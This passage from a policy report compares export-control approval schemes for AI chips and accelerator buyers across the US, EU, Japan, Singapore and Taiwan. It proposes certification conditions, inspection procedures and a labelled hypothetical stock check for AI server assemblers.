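5. If none of this works, the foundry has to treat the chip as 3A090.a.

Approval therefore gives weight to a company's statement on one technical question, but it does not permit a sale. NVIDIA, for example, is an approved designer but still needs a licence to send an H200 to China.

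BIS and the other agencies chose the first approved firms, 33 designers and 24 packaging companies, without requiring them to apply. They used public and government information on such things as ownership, compliance history and the volume of the firms' chip trade. The designers include AMD, Apple and NVIDIA, but also Boeing, Tesla and Block, a payments company that designs bitcoin-mining chips. BIS promised to contact the listed companies afterwards to make sure they complied. This was a fairly light test, though most of the firms are large companies that the agencies already knew well.

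New applicants must meet more requirements. Under BIS's *Approved integrated circuit designers list and approved "OSAT" companies list*, a company can't join if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. It must also have designed, assembled, tested or packaged chips, or have credible plans to do so. It must send BIS details of its ownership and record-keeping and, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, agree to on-site reviews. It must also give every name it trades under and a physical address, which cannot be a post office box, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 748*.

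The End-User Review Committee decides which companies to approve. The Commerce Department chairs it, and State, Defense and Energy also have seats. These requests follow the procedure in BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, which requires a unanimous vote to admit a company but only a majority to remove one. The committee has 30 days from the circulation of a complete application, not counting time spent waiting for more information. A refusal creates no new licence requirement. An approved company must promptly report any material change, request a new listing if its control changes, and ask to be removed if it can no longer meet the conditions.

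The authorised designers in step 3 need no committee, so BIS monitors them through the foundries. Every quarter a foundry reports each such designer's name and address, with the products and quantities it has sold to that designer. It also completes a vetting form that covers, among other things, whether any party is on a US screening list, whether a freight forwarder appears as the final destination, and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. The foundry must investigate any unresolved "yes" before it goes ahead. These questions would have suited the Earthmade case, since shipping companies paid for the servers, but foundries complete the form for chip designers and nobody has to complete it for server buyers.

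So far there have mostly been delays. BIS originally planned that after 13 April 2026 a designer could be authorised only if it had applied for full approval, and then for no more than 180 days. *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December, partly to give BIS more time to process applications. A designer that applies on the last day would keep its temporary status until 29 June 2027. BIS estimated that the extension would bring 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers. Those are paperwork estimates, not a forecast pass rate, but the agency evidently did not expect to approve everyone quickly.

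### How BIS narrowed the routes in November 2026

The November rule closed step 4 to many designers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a designer can no longer rely on the transistor count if it is located, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in a country in Group D:1, D:4 or D:5 or in one of the five countries that BIS now treats as diversion risks. Such a designer generally has to be approved or authorised. A Malaysian company can't be authorised, because Malaysia is in neither A:1 nor A:5, so it must get approval even for a modest phone chip.

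A second change widened the licence requirement for foundries that cannot overturn the presumption. Until November, a Taiwanese foundry in that position could still ship the chip to France without a licence in most cases. Under the new rule, it needs a licence for any destination if the designer is neither approved nor authorised.

Israeli companies are the most clearly disadvantaged. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that they can't qualify as authorised, so those without approval will face immediate disruption. The original list of 33 designers included no Israeli company. The United Arab Emirates, however, moved from Group D:4 to Group A:5 in July 2026 for reasons that had little to do with chip design. As the rules are written, a designer headquartered in Abu Dhabi can now be authorised without any vetting by the committee, at least until the December deadline.

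The location test also applies to designers but not to packagers. In June 2025, BIS's *Supplement No. 7 to Part 740* included KESM Industries of Malaysia and HT Micron of Brazil. Both countries are among the five diversion risks, but the November rule only stopped such companies' transistor counts from being used for certain designers' chips. It seems reasonable to trust a vetted company in a risky country. The same reasoning would favour a quick approval process for Malaysian and Israeli designers, but BIS has not yet shown that it can run one.

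The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it made the change to increase oversight, because companies from certain countries could previously use advanced factories in a third country without US government review. The drawback is that a determined buyer can hide who owns a company, whereas a packager can check a chip's transistor count. BIS has kept both tests, but for designers in the listed countries the outcome now depends on whether officials judge the company correctly.

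### Validated end users

A validated end user is a buyer that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has vetted in advance, so suppliers can send it agreed types of goods without a licence for each shipment. The general programme dates from 2007 and covers only sites in China and India. According to BIS, either the buyer or its supplier can apply, and the reviewing committee considers the buyer's compliance record, its relationships with other companies and whether it uses such goods only for appropriate purposes.

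After approval, the buyer must use or consume the goods at a site it controls and can pass them on only as BIS allows. In China it can use them only for civil purposes. Foreign suppliers that reexport goods to the buyer must report the quantities and values to BIS each year. The buyer must also accept on-site reviews by American officials, but a Chinese company's consent is of limited use if the Chinese government won't admit the inspectors. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, raised this problem in 2008.

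Approval has not reliably predicted how the US government would later view a company. BIS's first list of approved firms, in October 2007, included the Chinese foundry SMIC. In December 2020, BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, citing the company's links to China's military industry.

BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) made the most important withdrawal, which had nothing to do with misconduct. It ended the validated end-user status of chip factories that Samsung and SK Hynix run in China, and of a plant in Dalian that had belonged to Intel. BIS called the arrangement a "loophole" and objected that "No U.S.-owned fab has this privilege". It gave the companies 120 days to apply for and obtain licences, and said it would license them to keep the existing factories running but not to expand them or upgrade their technology. At the end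 of 2025 the press reported that Samsung and SK Hynix had received approvals for 2026 only.

Samsung could have complied perfectly and still lost the benefit, because the government had changed its mind about the policy. Companies deciding whether to spend money on a certificate will remember this. Firms have less reason to invest in compliance if they can lose their approval at short notice for reasons outside their control, although a government would be unwise to promise never to change a rule about China.

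*Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (BIS, 2024) extended the idea to data centres. An operator in a country to which accelerator exports required a licence, other than a D:5 country or Macau, could apply to receive accelerators without a separate licence for each order. It had to describe its customers and its physical and computer security, on top of the usual requirements.

In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule split this status in two. A "universal" validated end user, from the United States or one of 18 close partners, could have built data centres in most of the world with a single approval. It would have had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in the United States and the partner countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one other country. American companies would have had to keep half of theirs in the United States. A "national" validated end user,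 from almost anywhere else outside the D:5 countries and Macau, would have needed approval for each country and faced a cap in each that rose to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

The November 2026 rule kept the general programme but abolished the data-centre version, under which BIS does not seem to have announced any approvals. That version was the only American scheme designed to examine a data centre before accelerators arrived there, though the caps made it much more complicated than that purpose required.

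### Certifications that buyers sign themselves

The AI Diffusion Rule also relied on certifications by buyers. One exception to its licence requirement, for small orders, let a customer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) compares with the White House's figure of roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs. Before delivery, the customer had to certify to its supplier that it was within the allowance. Another exception, for companies from close partner countries, also required a signed statement from the recipient.

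No official made a finding about the buyer under either exception, so both relied on promises rather than an approved status. A supplier can't see what its customer has ordered from a competitor, so the customer's word would have been its main evidence of the yearly total. The false statements alleged in Singapore's Aperia case were similar. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule and has now removed both exceptions, so there is no record of how well the promises would have worked.

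### The approved buyers in the United Arab Emirates

One American list of approved accelerator buyers is in force. Since July 2026, under BIS's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a seller needs a licence to send accelerators to the UAE unless the ultimate consignee and every end user there are on the list. The list covers:

- UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry, but not state-owned companies or contractors
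- two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, along with their subsidiaries

The listed companies can receive accelerators in the UAE without a licence, and the published text sets no limit on how many. The general bans on certain end uses and end users still apply, so a listed company can't take delivery on behalf of a Chinese one.

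Other companies in the UAE can apply. The Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy departments have no formal role in this decision, though either can block approval of a validated end user with a single vote. The published criteria are also less detailed than those for validated end users. For military and other sensitive goods, BIS says it will consider the applicant's compliance capabilities and track record, but it gives no separate test of how a data centre protects its accelerators.

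G42 and Core42 will lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or BIS approves them again, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) and the rule's text. Becoming American companies would make them easier for American courts to reach, but would do little by itself to show where their servers are or who is using them.

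A company outside the list can still take part in the market, but it needs a licence. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS presumes it should approve licence applications for the UAE. The list therefore mainly saves companies time and paperwork, and has less effect on who gets chips.

The rule does not require approval of anyone between the manufacturer and the buyer. An exporter could buy servers through a distributor and ship them through a warehouse unknown to BIS, as long as the final recipient and users are on the list. Several of the diversion cases allegedly depended on an intermediary of this kind.

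### Registration under ITAR

Under ITAR, a company in the United States must register with the State Department if it makes or exports defence articles or provides defence services, even once. Brokers, who arrange arms deals between other parties, must register separately, as must foreign brokers that Americans own or control.

The company files a statement of its business, owners and senior officers, discloses certain indictments and convictions, and pays a yearly fee. The fee for a new registrant has been $3,000 since January 2025. The company must report changes in its ownership or senior management within five days, and it must give 60 days' notice before selling itself to a foreign buyer.

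Registering with the State Department does not by itself allow a company to export anything. A company must generally register before it can apply for a licence, and under the regulations the main purpose of registration is to give the government information about who is in the business. The department does not certify that a registrant's compliance is adequate. A registration lapses if the company doesn't renew it each year, and the department can bar a firm that breaks the rules from taking part in arms exports.

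Registration is the easiest of these schemes to copy, because officials collect facts without judging each applicant. The satellite makers' trouble came from ITAR's licences and its control over components, and had little to do with registration. BIS has no equivalent register of accelerator dealers. One would have drawn attention to a newcomer such as ALX Solutions if someone had read the entries. But a dishonest firm can also register, and buyers may mistake a registration number for an endorsement.

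### Bulk licences for exporters with compliance programmes

Outside the United States, regulators usually reward a trusted firm with a licence that covers many shipments. They assess the exporter, so these schemes are more relevant to an assembler than the American lists of designers and buyers.

The European Union's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 provides for a global export authorisation, which a national authority grants to one exporter for a type or category of goods and which can cover several named buyers or countries. The exporter must have an internal compliance programme unless the authority considers one unnecessary. The authorisation normally lasts up to two years, and the authority can suspend or revoke it. Each member state decides its own cases, so two assemblers with similar procedures could get different answers in Germany and the Netherlands.

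Japan's economy ministry offers several bulk licences, of which the special general bulk licence is the most closely tied to compliance. It requires an exporter to file its internal export-control rules with the ministry, report on how it applies them and accept inspection by officials. The licence covers set combinations of goods and destinations for up to three years. Singapore Customs issues bulk permits under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act to companies with an internal compliance programme, after assessing their procedures. A company without such a programme has to seek a permit for each transaction.

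Taiwan's version matters most for AI hardware because so many servers come from there. Under the Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Regulations Governing the Export and Import of Strategic High-tech Commodities* (2023), an ordinary export permit lasts six months and can cover several shipments. It can last two years if the destination country belongs to all four international control regimes, or if the exporter has shipped to the customer at least five times in six months. An "ICP Exporter", whose compliance programme the trade authority has recognised, can get a three-year permit for multiple countries, buyers and end users.

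The firm must send the authority a review of its own programme by 31 March each year. It loses both its status and the permit if it fails to do so, does not correct faults in its procedures in time, or breaks the export rules. These grounds are clear and concern the firm's own conduct, unlike the reasons BIS gave Samsung and SK Hynix.

Two features of Taiwan's rules for ICP Exporters would be awkward for AI servers. An ordinary exporter that wants to re-export goods needing another government's permission must submit that permission to the Taiwanese authority with its application, but an ICP Exporter applying for a three-year permit only has to keep it for later inspection. A server full of NVIDIA chips could therefore leave Taiwan before any official there had seen the American licence. The regulations also let a company's head office give the end-use assurance for sales within its own group,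 and excuse the exporter from supplying the transaction documents. This suits a manufacturer moving parts between its own plants, but a sale to an affiliate can be the last step before the goods go somewhere else.

It is hard to tell how much good these programmes do. Authorities give bulk licences to firms with clean records, so a low rate of violations among the holders might be due entirely to that selection. Taiwan's yearly self-review would also be unlikely to expose a founder like the one accused in the Supermicro case, because the company writes it.

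### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Who applies | What the firm must show | What approval allows | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US licence | The exporter or reexporter | The goods, buyer and end use of one sale | That quantity, to those parties | Completion, expiry or revocation |
| Approved chip designer | The designer (BIS chose the first 33) | Ownership, compliance record, ability to prevent diversion | Its word can overturn the 3A090.a presumption | Committee majority, or the firm's own request |
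| Authorised chip designer | Nobody until the end of 2026, then only applicants for approval | Headquarters in Taiwan or Group A:1 or A:5, and data for the foundry | The same, with quarterly reports by the foundry | 180 days after the application |
| Approved packaging company (OSAT) | The packager (BIS chose the first 24) | Much the same as a designer | Its transistor count can overturn the presumption for some designers | Committee majority, or the firm's own request |
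| Validated end user | The buyer or its supplier | Compliance record, proper use, consent to visits | Agreed goods without a licence for each shipment | Committee majority |
| Data-centre validated end user | The operator | The above, plus customers and security | Accelerators without a licence for each shipment | BIS abolished it in November 2026 |
| Diffusion Rule buyer statements | Nobody | A signed promise to the supplier | Exceptions for small orders and partner countries | BIS removed the exceptions in November 2026 |
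| UAE approved buyer | The buyer | Case-by-case judgement by the Commerce Secretary | Accelerators in the UAE without a licence | A change to the list; set date for G42 and Core42 |
| ITAR registration | The arms maker, exporter or broker | Business, owners, officers, legal record | No export, but the firm can apply for licences | Lapses without yearly renewal |
| EU global authorisation | The exporter | Usually a compliance programme | A category of goods to named buyers or countries, usually up to two years | The national authority suspends or revokes it |
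| Japan special general bulk licence | The exporter | Compliance rules on file and open to inspection | Set goods and destinations, up to three years | Expiry or cancellation by the ministry |
| Singapore bulk permit | The exporter | A compliance programme that Customs has assessed | Repeated shipments of approved goods | Expiry or cancellation by Customs |
| Taiwan ICP Exporter | The exporter | A recognised programme and a yearly review | Many countries and buyers for three years | Missed review, uncorrected faults or a violation |

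### Whether any scheme certifies server assemblers

None of these schemes certifies a company as a builder of AI servers. Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Cisco sell servers, but they are on BIS's original list of approved chip designers because they also design chips. Dell, Supermicro, Foxconn, Wistron and Gigabyte are not on that list.

A server assembler could not join as a packaging company. The regulation mentions firms that have "assembled" integrated circuits, but the word there refers to putting silicon into a package, which server makers don't do. A listing would also be of no use to them, because it helps a company prove that a chip is not an accelerator, and an assembler that buys H200s already knows that they are accelerators.

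Validated end-user status also fits assemblers poorly, because the approved buyer must keep the goods at its own site, consume them or get permission to pass them on, and an assembler's business is to pass them on. The UAE list names final recipients and users, so an assembler would qualify only for servers it meant to run itself. ITAR registration would apply to a company that builds servers as military equipment, but not to one selling ordinary AI racks.

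Taiwan's scheme comes closest to certifying firms that export AI servers. A server maker there can become an ICP Exporter, which is a true certification because officials recognise the firm's internal control programme and give it an easier permit in return. But the status covers strategic goods of every kind. Its conditions include nothing specific to accelerators, such as checks on whether a buyer's site has enough electricity, and the permit is useful only for servers subject to Taiwan's export controls.

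The assembler does not always deal with BIS. In November 2026 Taiwan's economy ministry said that Taiwanese chip and AI server companies mainly build to order and that the American customer applies to BIS for any licence, according to UDN's *美國BIS對超級智慧晶片、伺服器遠端存取出口管制升級 經濟部說話了* (2026). Under that arrangement BIS learns about the brand and the buyer but may learn very little about the factory that ships the servers.

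American rules give assemblers one special benefit that doesn't require them to be approved. A licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing covers accelerators and servers going to a private company that will develop, produce or store them. The company can't be in a D:5 country or Macau, or have its headquarters or ultimate parent there, and for the most powerful chips the designer must be approved or authorised. BIS kept the exception in November 2026, and it remains available in some circumstances even for the five countries with diversion risks. The exception is useful because licensing every movement of parts between factories would slow production for little gain. But it also covers storage "in a warehouse or other similar facility", so a factory in Penang can receive a pallet of B200s and the warehouse next door can hold the finished racks, if both meet the conditions, without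 BIS having assessed either company.

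## Setting certification conditions for server assemblers and exporters

BIS's exception depends on a company's ownership and line of business, so BIS does not have to examine either building in Penang. A certificate would also require an official check of how the company handles the hardware. No government issues such a certificate for AI servers, so the conditions and procedure below are a proposal, based partly on rules for other trades. The figures in the stock check are invented.

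Certification has to suit both assembling servers and selling them, which different firms often do. A Taiwanese factory that builds to order may handle thousands of accelerators without choosing a buyer. Its American customer chooses the buyers and, as UDN reported, applies to BIS for any licence. A reseller such as Earthmade chooses buyers but may never unpack the hardware. The factory therefore mainly needs rules on custody, such as records and storage, while the reseller needs rules on whom it sells to. Both should have to identify their owners and undergo an outside audit.

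### Checking the buyer before the order

Export licensing starts when goods are about to cross a border, which can be too late. Liu Da-nien (2026) of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research points out in *出口管制走進公司治理*, an article on export controls and company governance, that the sellers in the Keelung case had at first declared the servers for use in Taiwan. There was therefore no export to license when Supermicro accepted the order.

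In July 2026 the legal bureau of Taiwan's legislature called for controls to apply earlier, according to the Taiwan edition of the *Epoch Times*. It was responding to the Keelung case, which coast guard investigators uncovered on 20 May. A second report in the paper describes the proposal as a management system that applies before the transaction, to stop goods from moving on through third countries.

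Such a system could require a government permit for every order, including domestic ones, or require the seller to investigate before committing to a sale. Permits would involve officials in ordinary sales between Taiwanese firms, even though most of those sales never lead to an export. A duty on the seller costs less and leaves the work to the people who talk to the customer, but it depends on the seller's reliability, which certification is a way to check.

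Taiwan already has an official list of warning signs. Under a 2022 notice, *戰略性高科技貨品種類*, goods that appear on no control list still count as strategic if a sale shows any one of them. The signs include a buyer with almost no business history, a freight forwarder as the final recipient, a late change of delivery address, and a customer who insists on buying equipment without understanding it or turns down routine installation and maintenance. Read literally, the notice would require a permit for an AI server sold to a freight forwarder, even though Taiwan has no control-list entry like 3A090. However, the seller's staff would have to notice the sign and act on it.

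The government has been encouraging exporters to set up internal compliance programmes. Liu wants firms to go further and investigate their customers' customers, who controls the buyer, and why the buyer needs so much sensitive equipment. They would also examine payment and delivery, refer unusual cases to senior staff, and stop the deal if necessary. Each firm's board would have to check that the system works in practice.

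None of this is compulsory for AI servers. Economy minister Kung Ming-hsin told Bloomberg that Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced semiconductors to its control list but gave no date, udn reported.

### The conditions and their costs

The table sets out nine proposed conditions. The costs are rough judgements, since no one has run such a scheme.

| Condition | Evidence for the inspector | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
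|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed ownership | Shareholdings traced to named people; notice of any change | Front companies | Low, unless the owners are hard to trace |
| Accountable officer | Terms of appointment, pay, and a log of overruled decisions | Sales managers who vouch for their own deals | A senior salary, or part of a director's time |
| Customer screening with power to stop an order | Files on accepted and refused orders; a live test of a blocked order | False end users | Staff time, delays and lost sales |
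| Serial-number records | The full history of any accelerator the inspector picks | Theft, substitution and slow tracing | Scanners and software |
| Secure storage | Entry logs, camera footage and a physical count | Theft, and dummies in place of real machines | Locked rooms and guards |
| Control of resellers and repairs | Contracts, resellers' sales reports, and serials of faulty parts | Onward sales, and "spare parts" that leave without review | High for firms with many resellers |
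| Reports of suspect orders | Reports made, and warnings that staff closed without one | A refused buyer moving to the next seller | Low for the firm, higher for officials |
| Outside audit | The auditor's working papers and choice of samples | Firms that mark their own work | Yearly fees |
| Protection for whistleblowers | A reporting channel outside management; later treatment of those who used it | Wrongdoing by senior people | Low |

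Ownership disclosures have to name the people who ultimately own a firm, because shell companies are quick and cheap to set up. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that a smuggler can set one up online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars (Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*). Wang Kuo-chen told the November hearing in Taipei that Chinese buyers use shell companies and also go through research institutes to find small suppliers, 呂 reported. The certificate should copy ITAR's five-day deadline for reporting changes of ownership, so that nobody can buy a firm with a clean record and use that record for a year.

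Hong Kong's Trade and Industry Department advises companies to appoint a director, or someone of similar standing, as trade control manager where they can. That manager's team assesses every product, and the business units follow its instructions. Seniority helps an accountable officer stand up to a sales department, but it does not guarantee independence, since one of the accused in the Supermicro case sat on the board. The officer's pay should not depend on sales, and the firm should have to notify the regulator before dismissing the officer and give the reason.

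An inspector can directly test whether the compliance officer has the power to stop an order. The officer blocks a dummy order in the firm's system, and a warehouse employee then tries to ship it. If the shipping label prints, the firm fails. The inspector can also ask how many orders the officer has refused. If a firm has sold thousands of servers in Southeast Asia and never refused an order, either its customers are unusually low-risk or it isn't checking them.

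Staff would need to scan each accelerator when it arrives, when it goes into a server, and when that server leaves. The record should link the accelerator's serial number to the server's, because a rack's serial number is on a label that anyone can move. Gigabyte used serial numbers to trace the rack in Shanghai to its Malaysian customer within weeks, so at least one large assembler already keeps usable records. The inspector can compare the assembler's records with the chip designer's list of what it delivered, which the assembler did not write.

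Customs could use the same serial numbers. Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute has identified controlled goods for the economy ministry for about 20 years, and since February 2024 customs officers have had access to a database of its past findings, according to the Control Yuan, the government's watchdog. A register of accelerator serial numbers would be a natural addition, allowing an officer who opened a crate marked as ordinary computers to look up the chips inside and see which firm last held them.

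Repairs need their own rule because replacement accelerators can be diverted too. A firm that sends a customer fifty spares should get fifty faulty units back or explain the shortfall. Contracts should require resellers to keep the same records, though the Shanghai rack shows that a clause against resale does little by itself. The certified firm should check a sample of its resellers' sales each year and stop supplying any reseller that refuses to show its records.

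Sellers should report suspect orders to the government, which can then warn every other seller. NVIDIA's private "no sell" list did not bind the other companies that could supply Megaspeed. A blacklist shared among competitors could also cost an honest buyer all its suppliers without the buyer learning why. Officials should be able to correct mistaken warnings, and buyers should not be able to sue a firm for reporting them in good faith.

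Audit and whistleblower protection matter most when the other conditions fail. Auditors should pick their own samples and send their findings to the regulator and the firm at the same time. Employees should be able to report to someone the founder can't dismiss. In 2025, US senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner proposed paying people who report export violations to BIS a share of the resulting fine. For a warehouse worker who sees someone removing serial labels, the money could matter as much as the protection.

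### From application to suspension

The procedure could run like this:

1. The firm applies. It names its owners, its officer, every site where it keeps accelerators and every reseller, and hands over three months of serial-number records. Officials get the chip designers' delivery records for the same months. They have 30 days to ask for more or to book an inspection, the same period that BIS's committee has for chip designers.
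2. Inspectors visit twice, once by appointment and once unannounced. They follow some accelerators forward from the designer's delivery list and others backward from the dispatch records, and run the blocked-order test.
3. The firm trades on trial for a year. It reconciles its stock every month and tells officials about each large order before accepting it.
4. The firm renews every two years, with an outside audit in each year and a different auditor after two renewals. If officials miss their own deadline, the old certificate continues.
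5. Officials suspend the certificate if they find false records, a refusal to admit inspectors, a shipment that the officer had blocked, or missing accelerators that the firm did not report.

The trial year is aimed at newcomers like ALX Solutions. They could still apply, but an official would review every large order during that year. Honest start-ups would face the same scrutiny and might lose customers who didn't want to wait. A shorter trial seems fair for firms whose owners already have a good record elsewhere.

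Officials have to be able to suspend a firm's certification within days, since a firm with something to hide could empty its warehouse in a week. But Supermicro supplies many legitimate data centres, and stopping all its sales would hurt those customers because of what a few of its staff allegedly did. A regulator with only that option will hesitate to use it, so it should also be able to suspend a single site, sales office or reseller, and to put an outside monitor in charge of releasing shipments while the rest of the firm carries on. The firm should get a hearing within 30 days.

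Officials should also keep policy changes out of the certification process, which BIS failed to do with Samsung and SK Hynix. If a government decides that no one should sell accelerators to some country, it can change the licensing rules for that country and leave existing certificates in place.

The threat of losing certification may deter assemblers more than a fine. The bill before Taiwan's legislature would punish unlicensed chip exports to China, including those through third countries, with up to ten years in prison and a fine of NT$5 million to NT$10 million, udn reported. The maximum fine is about $310,000, roughly what prosecutors say the fugitive in the Keelung case made on each server that reached China. An assembler with hundreds of millions of dollars in yearly sales would barely notice that fine, but could not easily survive six months without accelerators.

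### A stock check with invented figures

Suppose an assembler starts a quarter with 1,200 accelerators in stock, receives 10,000 more, and takes back 160 from customers for repair. It puts eight in each server. An inspector arrives the morning after the quarter ends and works out how many accelerators should be on site.

| Entry in the firm's records | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| Stock at the start | 1,200 |
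| Received from the chip designer | + 10,000 |
| Returned by customers | + 160 |
| Shipped in 1,150 servers | − 9,200 |
| Sent back to the designer as faulty | − 90 |
| Destroyed, with a witness's signature | − 10 |
| Expected stock | 2,060 |
| Stock that the inspector counts | 2,043 |
| Gap | 17 |

The inspector scans serial numbers and finds that 20 of the 2,060 accelerators that should be in the building are missing, while three others are on the shelves with no record of their arrival. A count of boxes would have offset the three against the 20 and shown a gap of only 17.

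Eight of the missing accelerators were in a server that left on the last evening of the quarter and that a clerk entered the next day. The carrier's receipt confirms this. Seven more went to customers as replacements for failed units, under repair tickets that the stock system did not pick up. The three surplus units are failed parts that those customers returned, so four have yet to come back. The inspector asks for proof of where those four are, because a customer may have kept working accelerators that it reported as dead.

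That leaves five accelerators with no explanation. Staff scanned them into the locked store, and nobody scanned them out.

An assembler that cannot account for five of 10,000 accelerators is missing 0.05 per cent of them. Setting a tolerance at that level would be a mistake, because a thief who knew it could steal up to it every quarter. An assembler that handled a million accelerators a year would lose 500 at that rate. But suspending a firm over five chips would teach every other firm to hide its losses. It would be better to require a report on each missing serial number and circulate the numbers to designers, repair shops and customs. The inspector then looks for a pattern. If all five vanished from the same tray on the same night shift, the firm has a thief. Another shortfall the next quarter would mean that its system for tracking stock doesn't work.

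The inspector must also check that the 2,043 units are real. Suppose someone has swapped 5 per cent of them for dummies. The chance that a random sample of *n* units contains no dummy is about 0.95ⁿ, so powering up 60 units gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Finding a swap of only 17 units with the same confidence would mean testing about 330. An inspector can therefore detect a large fraud in stock by testing relatively few units, as long as the inspector chooses the units and sees them run.

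None of this covers the 9,200 accelerators that the assembler shipped. Its books would balance even if 74 of its servers had gone to a buyer that sent them to China, as prosecutors allege happened in Taiwan. That would be 592 accelerators, compared with the five missing from the store. So the inspector should spend most of the visit on the dispatch records, pull the files on the largest orders, and compare the buyer on each invoice with the company that paid and the person who signed for delivery.

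### Who should run the scheme

Chip designers already certify their customers privately. NVIDIA's whitelist and its site inspections for large orders were, on paper, stricter than anything BIS requires for a sale to an ordinary foreign buyer. By July 2026, NVIDIA was reportedly tightening its checks on AI servers further (Chen 2026, *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*). Gigabyte has also promised closer checks since its rack turned up in Shanghai.

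Manufacturers know how many accelerators each assembler received, can refuse supply without going to court, and can change their rules in a day. But they earn money from the sales they are supposed to question, and their checks depend on their own employees, one of whom allegedly let the Flying Tiger order through. They also check only their own products. If NVIDIA ran the scheme, an assembler that disagreed with NVIDIA over prices, or wanted to sell more AMD servers, might fear losing its certificate.

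Private auditors could work across borders more easily than government inspectors, who need the host country's permission, but the firm they audit pays them. Carlotta Kozlowskyj (2026), in *AI Chip Smuggling*, lists fake compliance audits among the methods that got American AI hardware past the controls, alongside shell companies and intermediaries in Southeast Asia. An honest auditor can also do poor work if a client who dislikes the result can hire another.

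Only a government can demand bank records, admit a firm to a regulated trade and later expel it, but it is short of staff. Burga calls BIS chronically underfunded and understaffed, and the repeated delays in approving chip designers fit that description. Burga proposes that BIS certify chip models, rather than firms, if the models have security features such as a way of confirming their location. To make up for the staff shortage, applicants would have to prove their case, and BIS would call on the Defense Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology for technical help. Approval of a model would cover every identical chip.

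In one possible scheme for assemblers, the government would write the conditions, make the decisions and carry out unannounced visits. Private auditors would do the yearly counts. The government would choose each firm's auditor and pay it from a common fund to which all certified firms contribute. Designers would supply only delivery records. This arrangement would cost more than leaving the job to NVIDIA, but no one in it would gain from a sale that should not happen.

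Certificates would also have to be valid in more than one country. If U.S. officials inspect a factory in Taoyuan and Taiwanese officials inspect it again a month later, the second inspection will add little new information. The two governments already have a trade agreement that covers export rules, and they could agree to accept each other's inspections.

### Compulsory or voluntary

A voluntary certificate would offer faster licensing to firms that meet its conditions. Firms would join if the time saved was worth more than the cost of meeting them, and the time saved depends on how slow licensing is. Taiwan's trade administration allows three working days for a routine permit (貿易署, *戰略性高科技貨品(SHTC)輸出許可證審查作業流程圖*, 2024), and few firms would open their records to inspection to save so little time.

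Reviews take much longer when the goods or the buyer raise doubts. Officials can spend 10 working days on whether the stated use fits the goods and 15 on checks abroad. A meeting of several agencies can take another 10, and a final policy review 15, for a total of 50 working days if the steps run one after another. These sales most need a review, so a certificate should not let anyone skip it. A certified exporter could fairly expect officials to answer by a fixed date and to accept the company's own file on the buyer as a starting point.

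BIS has had more to offer since November 2026, when it extended its licence requirement to five more countries. Burga suggested a different reward, under which a company in a riskier country could have received the equivalent of 200 H100s a year without a licence, and up to 1,700 if the chips were certified as secure. BIS has since abolished the licence exception that plan depended on, but a larger allowance would still work as a reward under another rule.

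The deeper problem with a voluntary scheme is that resellers planning to lie about their buyers would stay out of it. They would not want to be inspected, and they could go on selling to countries where exports need no licence. Earthmade would have had no reason to apply. Certified firms would look safer than the rest, and perhaps would be, but diversion would continue among the uncertified firms.

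A compulsory scheme would have to cover domestic sales too, since the alleged smugglers bought their servers inside the United States or Taiwan before moving them. The simplest rule would allow sales of accelerators in commercial quantities only to certified firms or to customers that will run the hardware themselves. Sellers would routinely check the buyer's certificate, and officials would need to watch only the points where hardware leaves the certified chain.

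One possible threshold for a commercial quantity is the 3.2 million TPP a year that Burga proposed for uncertified chips, which equals about 200 H100s or 11 servers with eight B200s each. A university that upgraded its cluster and sold a few old machines would stay below it. Earthmade's order for 27 servers, assuming eight H100s in each, comes to about 3.4 million TPP, so that sale alone would have made the company subject to certification. Officials would have to add up the trade of all firms under the same owner, or a smuggler would divide the business among several.

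BIS could require smaller dealers only to register their name and address and report their sales each year. Requiring certification above the limit and registration below it seems the better choice, with quicker licensing for firms that keep a clean record. Certification should start with the few large assemblers that handle most of the hardware. If BIS required every reseller to have a certificate next spring, it would probably have to extend the deadline, as it did with the chip designers.

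### Insiders, paperwork and market power

Critics of certification can point to Supermicro, a listed company whose compliance team did check the buyer and which would very likely have obtained a certificate. Most of the conditions above would have done little to stop what prosecutors describe, since the ownership was public, the sales were on the books, and the servers left the factory with correct serial numbers. An independent officer and a protected channel for employees might have helped, because a fraud involving thousands of dummy servers requires many people to keep quiet. An outside auditor could also have insisted on switching on machines at the buyer's warehouse. But a certificate cannot rule out a conspiracy among senior people, so governments should not treat it as proof against one, and officials would still have to review the riskiest sales one by one.

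A more ordinary danger is that a firm will comply only on paper, by buying a manual, appointing a nominal officer and filing a spotless report every March. The best protection is for inspectors to choose what they examine and to prefer evidence the firm did not produce, such as the designer's delivery list, a carrier's receipt or a bank transfer. Inspectors still get used to familiar firms, so a regulator might also test firms with planted problems. For instance, an official could pose as a buyer with a freight forwarder's address to see whether anyone at the firm objects.

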